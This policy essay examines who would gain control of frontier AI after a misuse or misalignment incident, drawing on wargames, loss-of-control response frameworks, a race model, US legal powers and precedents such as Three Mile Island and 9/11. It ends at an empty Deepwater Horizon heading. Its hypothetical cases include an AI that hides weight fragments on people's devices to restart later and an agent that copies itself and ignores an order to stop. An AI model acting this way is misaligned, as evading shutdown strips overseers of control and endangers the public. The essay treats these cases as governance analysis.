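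Misuse prompts a defensive response, while uncontrollable AI prompts a halt. However, the scenarios came from a background paper that participants received before the workshop, so the organizers' framing probably explains much of this pattern. Participants also considered long-term futures and did not have to respond to a single incident.

Their recommendations included checks to stop a chief executive, a political or military leader, or a single country from using advanced AI for their own advantage. A hurried takeover after an accident could easily violate the checks on political or military leaders and on single countries.

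In "The Corked Bottle", a RAND scenario summarized by geopolitic.ro (2025), the world halts AGI development after a large AI malfunction. RAND chose that ending, so the scenario illustrates the hypothesis but does not test it.

### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Nationalization is most common in Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to develop AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

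In most games, states competed through companies by funding them, buying their services or forming public-private partnerships. In what the facilitators call "a large minority" of games, states raced each other directly, and they often had to nationalize companies to do so because the companies were ahead in research. The facilitators found that players representing China nationalized companies more readily, while players representing the United States more readily formed partnerships.

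Governments in the game usually reacted late. Sometimes they took strong action on safety early and then lost interest. The facilitators suspect that real governments could become complacent in the same way, and that only a warning shot would get their attention back.

These findings rest heavily on the memories of three facilitators who also co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from circles concerned about AI risk and may find a government takeover easier to imagine than an ordinary cabinet member would.

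### What the players asked for

| Exercise | Main shock | Single national project | New government powers or capacity | Partnership with companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes | Not among the reported priorities | Disease surveillance, intelligence, monitoring of proliferation | Yes |
| European exercises | Criminals misuse a state-backed model | The state already has a champion | Independent testing, crisis thresholds | Yes, with funding as leverage |
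| Two Moonshots | China's AGI program; a US company claims AGI | Not among the reported priorities | Ability to check technical claims | Yes, including investment and data |
| Canadian workshop | Five possible futures | Participants warned against control by any one party | Authorization before anyone develops AGI | Support for reliable AI tools |
| Intelligence Rising | A race between states and companies | Nationalization in a large minority of games | Mostly late and reactive | Yes, in most games |

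The hypothesis fits the misuse cases poorly. Players facing misuse asked for some help from security agencies, but they also wanted public health measures and independent tests of the developer's model. Players asked for expertise and partnership whether or not anyone had been harmed.

Forecasts about misalignment accidents have been tested less. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, which Smith and colleagues ran, included AI agents that nobody controlled, but the players wanted both military options and help from AI companies. Across all these exercises, nationalization is more clearly linked to a race with a rival state than to either type of incident.

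### Who leads when an AI is out of control

Response plans for loss of control assign jobs before an emergency, so they show more directly which institutions would gain power. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), divides the work between developers and governments. Developers would write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain a problem quickly. Governments would work with developers on a shared definition of loss of control, consider compulsory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and strengthen security around model weights.

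This division leaves the company in charge at the start. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a developer could decide for itself that the problem was under control. Mandatory reporting would limit that discretion, but officials would still rely on the developer to contain its own model.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives governments a larger role, which varies with the cause of the incident. The framework covers catastrophic incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No response would work in the impossible cases, so governments have to prepare for them beforehand, for example by equipping power plants with physical shutoffs that can't be bypassed by hacking. The extremely costly cases can be accidental or adversarial.

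People can lose control of AI by accident, without any AI trying to escape. Many AI agents may interact too fast for people to intervene, as in a stock market flash crash, or society may become so dependent on AI that people can't agree to switch it off. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which automatically cut off a system when it passes a preset limit and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them.

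In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against human control. A misalignment accident can be adversarial in this sense even though no person intended harm, because the developer's mistake has created an opponent that adapts. Officials would then take increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they were sure the AI was no longer a threat.

| Severity | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
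|---|---|---|
| Class 0: disruption of one data center at most | Operators use automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Developers or others monitor and isolate particular systems |
| Class 1: serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | National regulators order emergency shutdowns | Officials cut networks and computing power under national security authority |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Several countries shut systems down together | The highest political leaders shut down power or production |

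A misalignment accident strengthens regulators only if the AI isn't resisting efforts to stop it. If it is, authority moves toward the president and the security agencies, much as it would after a foreign attack. The most drastic decisions would have to be political, because Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of measures only when the incident does about as much damage as the measures would, and a Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

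The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify its cause. Yet officials would need to know whether the AI was resisting them before they could choose between the two columns. A cautious official might well assume it was, which would favor the security agencies from the first day.

Governments could also keep their emergency powers for a long time. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI hides pieces of its weights on people's devices, and a program restarts the AI after detecting news reports that governments are relaxing restrictions. Gruetzemacher also warns that a recovery that restores infrastructure but concentrates power would be inadequate. This warning is hard to reconcile with keeping restrictions until nobody doubts that the AI is gone.

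### Why a warning shot might not slow a race

A halt requires rivals to stop as well. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a frightening disaster would not persuade them. The paper models two states racing to deploy AGI and compares what each gets from deploying first with what it gets if the other does. It uses five quantities:

- V is the economic value of AGI.
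- π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend.
- D is the cost to each state if it is misaligned and causes a catastrophe.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second.

The payoffs for the leader (L) and the follower (F) are:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a global disaster hurts both states, whoever caused it. A state prefers to go first when L is greater than F. Subtracting one line from the other removes D altogether, and the value at which going first becomes worthwhile is:

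V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

As an invented example, suppose the cost of deployment is 10, the chance of alignment is 80% and the follower's share is zero. Going first is then better than following if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If AGI is worth 20 and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each state, the leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower's is −20. Both states expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose less, so each rushes to deploy.

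If a warning shot convinces everyone that a catastrophe would have a payoff of −1,000, the leader's expected payoff is −194 and the follower's is −200. The advantage of leading is still 6.

Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, the warning shot raises the value of AGI at which a state that only had to break even would deploy from 37.5 to 262.5. The threshold for racing stays at 12.5, so the region gets larger as the danger grows.

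A warning shot speeds up the race if each state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, because it prevents the rival from deploying a more dangerous system. With a follower's share of zero, the threshold becomes:

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose a state gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's 75%. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the threshold economic value for deploying first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss would be 200, the state would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Within a country, the same reasoning favors backing the company whose model looks safest, as the president does in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

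### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the race is already under way and the rival won't stop. Each state therefore compares going first only with coming second, not with both waiting. If both could wait safely, each would get zero in the example above, which is better than −14, and a worse catastrophe would make waiting more attractive. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that models the choice before a race begins. They found that cooperation can be stable when the risk from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible, but they lead to opposite expectations about a warning shot, and which one applies depends on whether the United States and China could still agree to stop.

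The result also depends on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower kept half the value, nobody would gain by going first. Intelligence Rising gives some reason to doubt that the follower would get so little, since teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time and several of them ended up sharing power.

Each state must also expect the same loss whoever deploys. One state's loss can differ from the other's, because each compares only its own payoffs. But many warning shots would hurt mainly the country or company responsible, through local deaths, lawsuits and lost customers, and those losses don't cancel out when a state compares deploying with letting the other deploy.

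Finally, the type of incident can matter even within Tan's model. Tan assumes that a warning shot changes beliefs about how harmful a catastrophe would be, but a misalignment accident might do more to change beliefs about how likely one is. If both states cut their estimate of the chance that an AGI is aligned from 80% to 40%, the threshold for racing doubles from 12.5 to 25, and a state with an AGI worth 20 would wait. A state might also conclude that its rival's systems were safer than its own, in which case a larger potential catastrophe would make it more willing to let the rival go first. A misuse attack would be less likely to have these effects, because it may reveal little about whether the model obeys its developer.

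Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could require a developer to post a deposit, which the developer would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To make the states as cautious as would be best for them jointly, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a catastrophe to one state. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment. Alternatively, a treaty could guarantee the follower a share of the benefits. In the example, a deposit of 200 or a share of 40% would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. Monitoring could calm the early part of a race, but a state that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

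A US government takeover of American AI companies might end the race between them but not the race with China. An accident could therefore put a government in charge of AI development without slowing it down.

### When an incident is both

Many incidents would combine misuse and misalignment. Viral Uplift partly does, since a weapon that someone made with AI escapes by accident.

The theft of a model combines misuse by the thief with negligence by the developer. In expert discussions summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants worried that security at many AI companies is still closer to that of a university or a startup. They considered the theft of weights a strategic danger because many different groups could adapt a stolen model as a weapon. Theft was also among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. Blaming the thief leads to much the same remedy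 as blaming the company, which is to have government security staff guard the weights. Security agencies have a stronger claim to control in this case than in other cases that mix misuse with developer fault.

An incident is harder to classify as misuse or misalignment when an AI agent exceeds a criminal's instructions. Suppose an extortionist tells an agent to lock one hospital's records and demand a ransom. The agent gets in through a software supplier, copies itself to the supplier's servers and locks the records of forty more hospitals. The extortionist orders it to stop, but it carries on.

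The FBI can arrest the extortionist, but that won't free the records. Someone also has to find and isolate the agent's copies, which is a loss-of-control problem, and the developer's engineers may be the only people who understand how the agent behaves. Gruetzemacher accepts that accidental and adversarial cases can overlap, and this case also involves a criminal. The FBI, CISA and the developer would probably all have essential work in the first week.

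The argument over lasting control would come later. The developer would emphasize the extortionist, because a crime is a reason for stricter checks on customers. Supporters of a regulator would emphasize the ignored order to stop. The company would have to explain why its agent kept going if its logs contain that order, but otherwise it could argue that the agent was doing what a criminal wanted.

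## What US law lets each actor take over

Whoever wins the argument about blame still needs legal authority to act on it. US law makes it fairly easy to stop a company from distributing a model, harder to make the company supply one to the government, and very hard to take over the company itself. The quickest routes to the six powers that make up control are:

| Power | Who could move first | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
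|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Congress, or a company willing to sell shares | A new statute or an ordinary contract | Compensation at market value |
| Custody of the weights | The FBI, by copying them as evidence | A search warrant | A warrant doesn't entitle other agencies to use the model |
| Authority over training | The Commerce Department, indirectly, by diverting chips | Defense Production Act, Title I | No federal statute deals directly with training runs |
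| Release authority | The Commerce Department | Export controls | They don't cover purely domestic use |
| Access for the state's own use | The Pentagon | A contract, or a Title I order | The company may dispute the terms |
| Access to computing power | The Commerce Department | Defense Production Act, Title I | The Act is about to expire |

### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which people often have in mind when they talk about nationalizing AI companies, no longer includes a general power to seize property. Congress passed it with seven titles in 1950, for the Korean War. Title II let the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the titles on prices and wages, labor disputes and credit. Only Titles I, III and VII remain.

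Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders when he considers it necessary for national defense. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Before he controls the civilian distribution of a material, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Presidents interpret "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has used the Act to fund a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, so frontier AI would easily qualify as national defense.

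These powers work better for chips and electricity than for models. A developer with a priority contract can pass the priority to its suppliers, so officials could make every cloud provider put one company's work first. The forced sale of rivals' computing power in *AI 2027* looks more like requisition under the expired Title II, and the rivals would have a good case if they sued.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legal answer depends on what exactly the government demands. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders suggest where the lines are:

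- A company would find it hard to refuse an order for a model it already sells, on its usual terms.
- It may normally reject a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, which could include a ban on certain uses.
- It may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, such as a version retrained to stop refusing military requests.
- It may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, which might cover an unreleased research model.

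Commerce can override these grounds for refusal, and a court would then have to decide whether the statute allows that. Title I also excludes employment contracts, so officials can't use it to make a researcher stay. The maximum penalty for a willful violation is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. An AI company could easily pay the fine, but the prison term might worry its executives.

Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Outside an emergency, purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress set aside $1 billion in 2025, and the energy projects that Roll Call lists could take as much as about $590 million of it. The $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027 is about 1.5% of the $2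 trillion that Anthropic may be worth. Title III could help a national champion build a data center, but its funding is too small to buy the company.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains several smaller powers. Officials can demand information from industry, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. The president can call on a volunteer pool of industry executives to serve in government. He can also sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, which give participants a defense against antitrust suits. That defense could matter more to a government-led consortium than any power to compel companies.

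### An expiry date in December

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. The date comes from a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026) that the president signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The invented grid attack takes place in January 2027, so the president might not have Title I powers by then. Congress will probably extend the Act, as it has at least 53 times, but Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one of them in October and November 2025.

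A few provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. They include the provisions on voluntary agreements, on liability protection for companies that comply with DPA orders, and on the review of foreign investments. If the act lapsed, the government would therefore lose its main powers to compel companies but could still help them cooperate.

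A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and restrict the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. The restriction would have little effect after a deadly attack, because the president would surely declare an emergency. It would matter more in an ordinary contract dispute like the one in February.

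### Emergency powers and letters to one company

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president wide powers over transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then freeze assets and prohibit dealings within hours, but freezing an asset doesn't transfer it to the government. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners involved in the attack.

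The president's powers under IEEPA therefore depend heavily on who is found responsible for the incident. If a Chinese unit attacked the grid, the president could use the law against that unit and anyone supplying it with computing power. If an American company's model escaped during a test, he would struggle to identify a foreign threat. He might point to the developer's foreign investors, but a court could reasonably see that as a pretext.

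The government can use export controls regardless of who is to blame for an incident. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date, and the president doesn't need to declare an emergency to use it. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a license to export a particular item by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, without public notice or a new regulation. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

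This explains how Commerce could act so quickly against Anthropic in June 2026. But if a company could reliably identify its foreign users, as Anthropic could not, it could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. The government might then lose its quickest way to stop a model that criminals in the US were using.

### Blacklisting and secrecy

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company from contracts for sensitive military and intelligence systems. A separate 2018 law lets officials exclude a company across the federal government, usually after giving it 30 days to respond. Neither gives officials any power over the company's other customers. Hegseth used a designation against Anthropic after the DPA threat, and Lawfare argued that it would fail in court. A designation is also a poor way to gain control, because it cuts the government off from the model. Under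 Hegseth's order, the military would keep using Anthropic's services during a six-month transition.

The government also has limited power to classify privately developed AI. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it, so a model that a company trained with its own money normally doesn't qualify. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, since the Atomic Energy Act covers such information even when private researchers create it. The government can also impose secrecy on an invention, but only if someone applies for a patent, and AI companies can keep their methods secret without applying for one.

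The government usually gets around this with a contract. A company that accepts classified work also accepts security clearances, guarded buildings and inspections. The NSA staff who guard model weights in the written scenarios would most likely arrive under such a contract, which would require the company's consent.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The most important limit on a president acting alone comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed, 6 to 3, on June 2.

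Courts still judge presidential power by the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. When Congress has been silent, he is in a "zone of twilight", where his authority may depend on events. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and he can then rely only on powers the Constitution gives him alone.

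If a president seized an AI laboratory, the laboratory's lawyers would argue that he was acting against the will of Congress, which deliberately let the power to requisition property expire. The government would reply that letting a power expire does not forbid its use, and that deaths from an AI incident justify a seizure more strongly than the threatened steel strike did in 1952. The laboratory probably has the better argument, because a president today would have even less statutory support than Truman had. Title II of the Defense Production Act, which allowed requisitions, was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills, though his lawyers said its procedures were too slow for the crisis.

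Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act is the only real seizure law still in force. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. President George H. W. Bush invoked it in January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as an "article" or a laboratory as a "plant".

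Judges tend to accept a president's claim that an emergency exists, but they are less willing to let him claim more power than a statute gives him. In 2020 federal courts blocked Trump's attempt to restrict the Chinese-owned app TikTok under IEEPA. Congress then passed a law that required TikTok's owner to sell it or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. In February 2026 the Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. These cases suggest that a company has a fair chance of winning in court against a president acting alone, but a poor one if Congress has backed him.

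### Who pays

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually market value, when it takes private property. Trade secrets count as property, so the rule would probably cover model weights and training methods. This requirement doesn't necessarily prevent a lawful seizure, because the owner can sue for the money afterward.

Under two Supreme Court precedents, the government may owe nothing if it orders a model offline, but it could owe hundreds of billions of dollars if it takes over the laboratory. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free miners for more useful work, and in 1958 the Court held that this was not a taking that required compensation. But when the government took possession of coal mines in 1943, the Court made it pay for the resulting losses, even though the owners' managers had stayed in place.

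Someone would also have to pay the salaries and cloud bills. A standing fund covers court judgments, but agencies can't spend money on operations unless Congress has provided it. Under the stopgap law, the Pentagon can't use its regular funds to start projects that had no money in fiscal 2026. If Congress extended that law unchanged into January, a new military AI project would need a special exception.

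### Which outcomes need Congress

| Outcome | What the president can do alone | What needs Congress | What a willing company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and White House staff | Withdraw models through export controls; press for advance clearance | A binding permit system | Early access and informal clearance |
| Military or intelligence agencies | Place priority orders while the DPA is in force | Clear authority to seize a laboratory; a large budget | Guards, clearances and copies of models on classified networks |
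| Civilian agency | Assign staff and run voluntary tests | A veto over domestic releases | Access for testers |
| National champion | Steer contracts and priority for chips | Very large sums | Almost everything else |
| Government-led consortium | Sponsor a voluntary agreement | A forced merger | Researchers, models and computers |
| Private control under closer regulation | Attach conditions to federal contracts | General duties to report and submit to audits | Voluntary audits |
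| Dispersal | Restrict models before publication | Broader limits on open-weight models | One developer's decision to publish is enough |

The national champion is the easiest lasting outcome to reach without Congress. It needs one company that wants the contracts, and rivals who object to the favoritism have few legal grounds to stop it. Congress may make this slightly harder. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Senate defense panel wants limits on the Pentagon's equity investments, an oversight board and regular briefings. H.R. 7688 would also set rules for Defense Production Act money spent on shares.

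A civilian regulator with a real veto is probably the most familiar response to an industrial accident, but the president can't create one by order. So officials who want quick results after an accident will be tempted to use export controls, even if almost everyone agrees that a regulator would suit the problem better.

Nationalization has appeared in bills only as an option to study. The Cairo Review sees a sign of contingency planning in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used similar language in S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Their bill would have the Energy Department prepare options for Congress but would not authorize a takeover. Any bill not enacted by January 3, 2027, expires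 with the current Congress.

### Could the state run a seized laboratory?

Even a lawful takeover might fail. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nationalization would make the United States lose the technological race with its rivals. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) describes his March 2026 argument as being about organizational capacity rather than ideology. Cowen also discussed the June export order in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*.

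The most detailed version of the argument is in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory. Laboratories have no fixed recipe for a leading model, and a few researchers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. These researchers can easily change employers, and many are already rich. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still didn't regain a leading position.

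In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces an AI company to hand over an existing model, but competitors overtake it within three months. The government then gets the company's latest model, which refuses some military requests because of its training, so officials compel the company to retrain it. The staff take twice as long as usual, and three or four key people leave within a month. Investors worry that the government could take the company's technology, so the company struggles to raise money for the computing power it has committed to buy. The government guarantees those commitments in return for board seats and more oversight, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

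In the scenario, a single company resists during a dispute over contract terms. After a deadly attack, employees might be much more willing to help. Officials could also leave the managers in place, as Truman did when he had the steel companies' presidents run the mills for the government. More importantly, the decline is a failure only if the government wants to stay ahead, and a government that took over a laboratory after a misalignment accident might welcome a slowdown.

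Others reply that if AI systems did most of the research, whoever held the weights and the computers could continue it after the staff had left. The Cairo Review mentions a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic wrote that models are getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. jhallard's own account gives this some support, since he thinks better coding models already help develop the next ones faster.

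But a seized model might refuse to do the research, as the model in jhallard's story refuses military requests. Someone would also have to choose the goals and check the results, and officials would struggle to do either after losing the laboratory's experts. After a misalignment accident, the automated researchers might be copies of the system that caused it. The reply is strongest if the incident is a misuse attack, after which officials still trust the model, and if it happens several years from now.

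### The morning after the grid attack

Suppose it is the first morning of the January blackout, and investigators know which American model the hackers used but not who the hackers are.

**Within a day**, the company can close the hackers' accounts and switch the model off. It can also give the FBI user records voluntarily, because federal law allows this when lives are in danger, and a judge can issue a warrant for the rest. The president can declare a grid security emergency, which lets the energy secretary give orders to electricity operators for 15 days at a time. Congress created that power for attacks like this one, but it gives the secretary no general authority over AI companies. The Commerce Department can send its letter, which may force the model offline worldwide. If intelligence suggests the attack came from abroad, the president can also declare an emergency under IEEPA. By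 the evening, officials may well control the model's release in practice, but they have no right to run the model or direct the company's research.

Within a month, the Pentagon can place priority orders for models and computing power if the Defense Production Act is still in force. The company will probably accept some NSA guards, because refusing would look bad. Other developers may offer help, hoping to become the government's preferred supplier. If the president has tried to seize the laboratory, a district judge could already have ruled against him, as one did in 1952. Congress can approve emergency money in days if its leaders agree, but any AI bill has to be reintroduced because the new Congress has only just met.

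Within a year, Congress can create a regulator, require companies to report incidents, or authorize and fund a takeover. The Supreme Court can decide whether the first orders were lawful. An IEEPA emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it, but the export restrictions can continue without a vote or a new declaration. If Congress has passed nothing by then, the Commerce Department and the White House will keep the release authority they took on the first day, and the Pentagon will have whatever access it has negotiated.

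## Institutions created after Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon

If Congress acts in the year after an AI incident, it will probably borrow from earlier responses to disasters. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the September 11, 2001 attacks and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill all led to new or reorganized institutions. Unlike the technology projects in the 2025 forecasting workshop, each case shows who gained power over an existing industry.

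The three cases suggest that power shifts differently after an attack than after an accident. After 9/11, the president and the security agencies gained power, and the government took over airport screening from private companies. After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, officials reorganized the regulator, and the industry set up a body to inspect itself.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. In one projection, it would cause 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, compared with about 325,000 from other causes. The accident still cost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion and badly frightened people nearby.

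President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission found in its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) that the operators had made the decisive mistakes, but that they were poorly trained, had confusing instructions, and faced more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied the reactor system had warned 13 months before the accident that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, but nobody sent the plants new instructions. The commission also faulted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for concentrating on equipment and neglecting the people running it.

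Five commissioners with equal authority led the NRC. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace them with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president could dismiss at will. This would have given the White House more control over nuclear safety.

Carter chose a milder reform. On December 7, 1979, he promised to strengthen the NRC's chair (*President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, 1979). The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) gave the chair authority over most of the staff and all the NRC's powers in an emergency at a particular plant. The five commissioners together kept control of policy, rules and formal rulings. In a fact sheet, *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), the White House argued that a committee should not manage an emergency, but that the other commissioners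 should be able to hold the chair to account. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, also thought a commission was better at deciding policy (GAO, *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*).

After congressional hearings, Carter amended the plan to require the chair to delegate daily management to the agency's executive director (Carter, 1980). On May 30, the House rejected an attempt to block the plan, and it took effect by October 1, about 18 months after the accident. Carter didn't need a new statute because a reorganization plan then took effect unless the House or the Senate objected, under a law that lapsed in 1984.

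Carter also put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of emergency planning and response outside the plants' boundaries. FEMA had opened four days after the accident began. The Kemeny Commission wanted FEMA to approve a state's emergency plan before a new plant there could get an operating license, which would have given the agency some influence over licensing.

President Carter refused to stop nuclear power for long. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had paused new licenses, and he asked it to finish its reforms within six months. He said that events in Iran had shown the danger of depending on imported oil, and that one nuclear plant could replace about 13 million barrels a year.

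The nuclear industry moved faster than the government. Loftness (1979), of the industry's research institute, told the NRC's chair that by September 5, 1979, eight weeks before the Kemeny Commission reported, executives had a steering committee and a draft plan for an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded INPO that December. The commission had argued that the industry must police its own standards, because meeting government rules doesn't guarantee safety.

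*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on Deepwater Horizon, describes how INPO worked by then. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent five or six weeks on each plant, including two weeks on site. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the utility under inspection. INPO graded each plant from 1 to 5 and revealed the grades privately to the 26 utilities' assembled chief executives. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades and charged more to cover badly run plants.

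INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania by embarrassing the owner, but it needed a regulator to close the plant. INPO's inspectors reported from 1984 that employees were sleeping on the job, and their complaints prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

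According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), every US utility with a nuclear plant is still a member of INPO. The NRC's chair calls INPO's reviews much more intrusive than the NRC's own, and has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. But only one of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program for new reactors has joined INPO's program for suppliers. Newcomers that have never run a reactor tend to see membership as more red tape.

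### The attacks of September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Airlines were then responsible for screening passengers under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, and they mostly hired private security companies to do it. Many politicians blamed the poorly paid screeners. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up in 2002, later found that the guidelines allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a screener who followed the guidelines could still have let a hijacker through with a knife.

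Congress took ten weeks after 9/11 to pass a law replacing private screening companies with federal employees at almost every airport. The Senate voted 100–0 for federal screeners in October. The House preferred to let the president choose between federal employees and contractors, but the Senate mostly got its way in the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed on November 19, 2001. The law created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), gave it the FAA's responsibility for aviation security and set a one-year deadline for hiring the screeners, which the TSA met. Five airports kept private screeners under federal supervision as a pilot program, and other airports could later apply to do the same.

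The airlines stayed private after 9/11. Eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that offered them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. In return for some of the guarantees, the government took rights to buy shares in the borrowers, but it did not try to run the companies.

The Department of Homeland Security began as a small White House office, which President Bush created by executive order in October 2001 and put under former Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge. Bush at first resisted calls for a full department. Members of Congress objected that Ridge, a presidential aide whom the Senate had not confirmed, would not formally testify to them. Bush changed his mind in June 2002 and signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25. The department absorbed all or part of 22 agencies, including the TSA, the Coast Guard and FEMA, most of them in March 2003.

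In early 2001, a commission under former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency, but few people in Washington took it up. The proposal gained enough votes to pass because of the September 11 attacks.

The intelligence reform took longest. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that agencies had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers and that nobody was really in charge of US intelligence as a whole. It recommended a national intelligence director with strong powers over budgets and staff. The Pentagon's allies in Congress fought to protect the military's control of its own intelligence agencies, and the law that Bush signed on December 17, 2004 was a compromise. The director of national intelligence oversees the combined budget and advises the president, but the NSA and other large agencies remained part of the Pentagon. Two decades later,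 Trump chose the director to lead his AI task force.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

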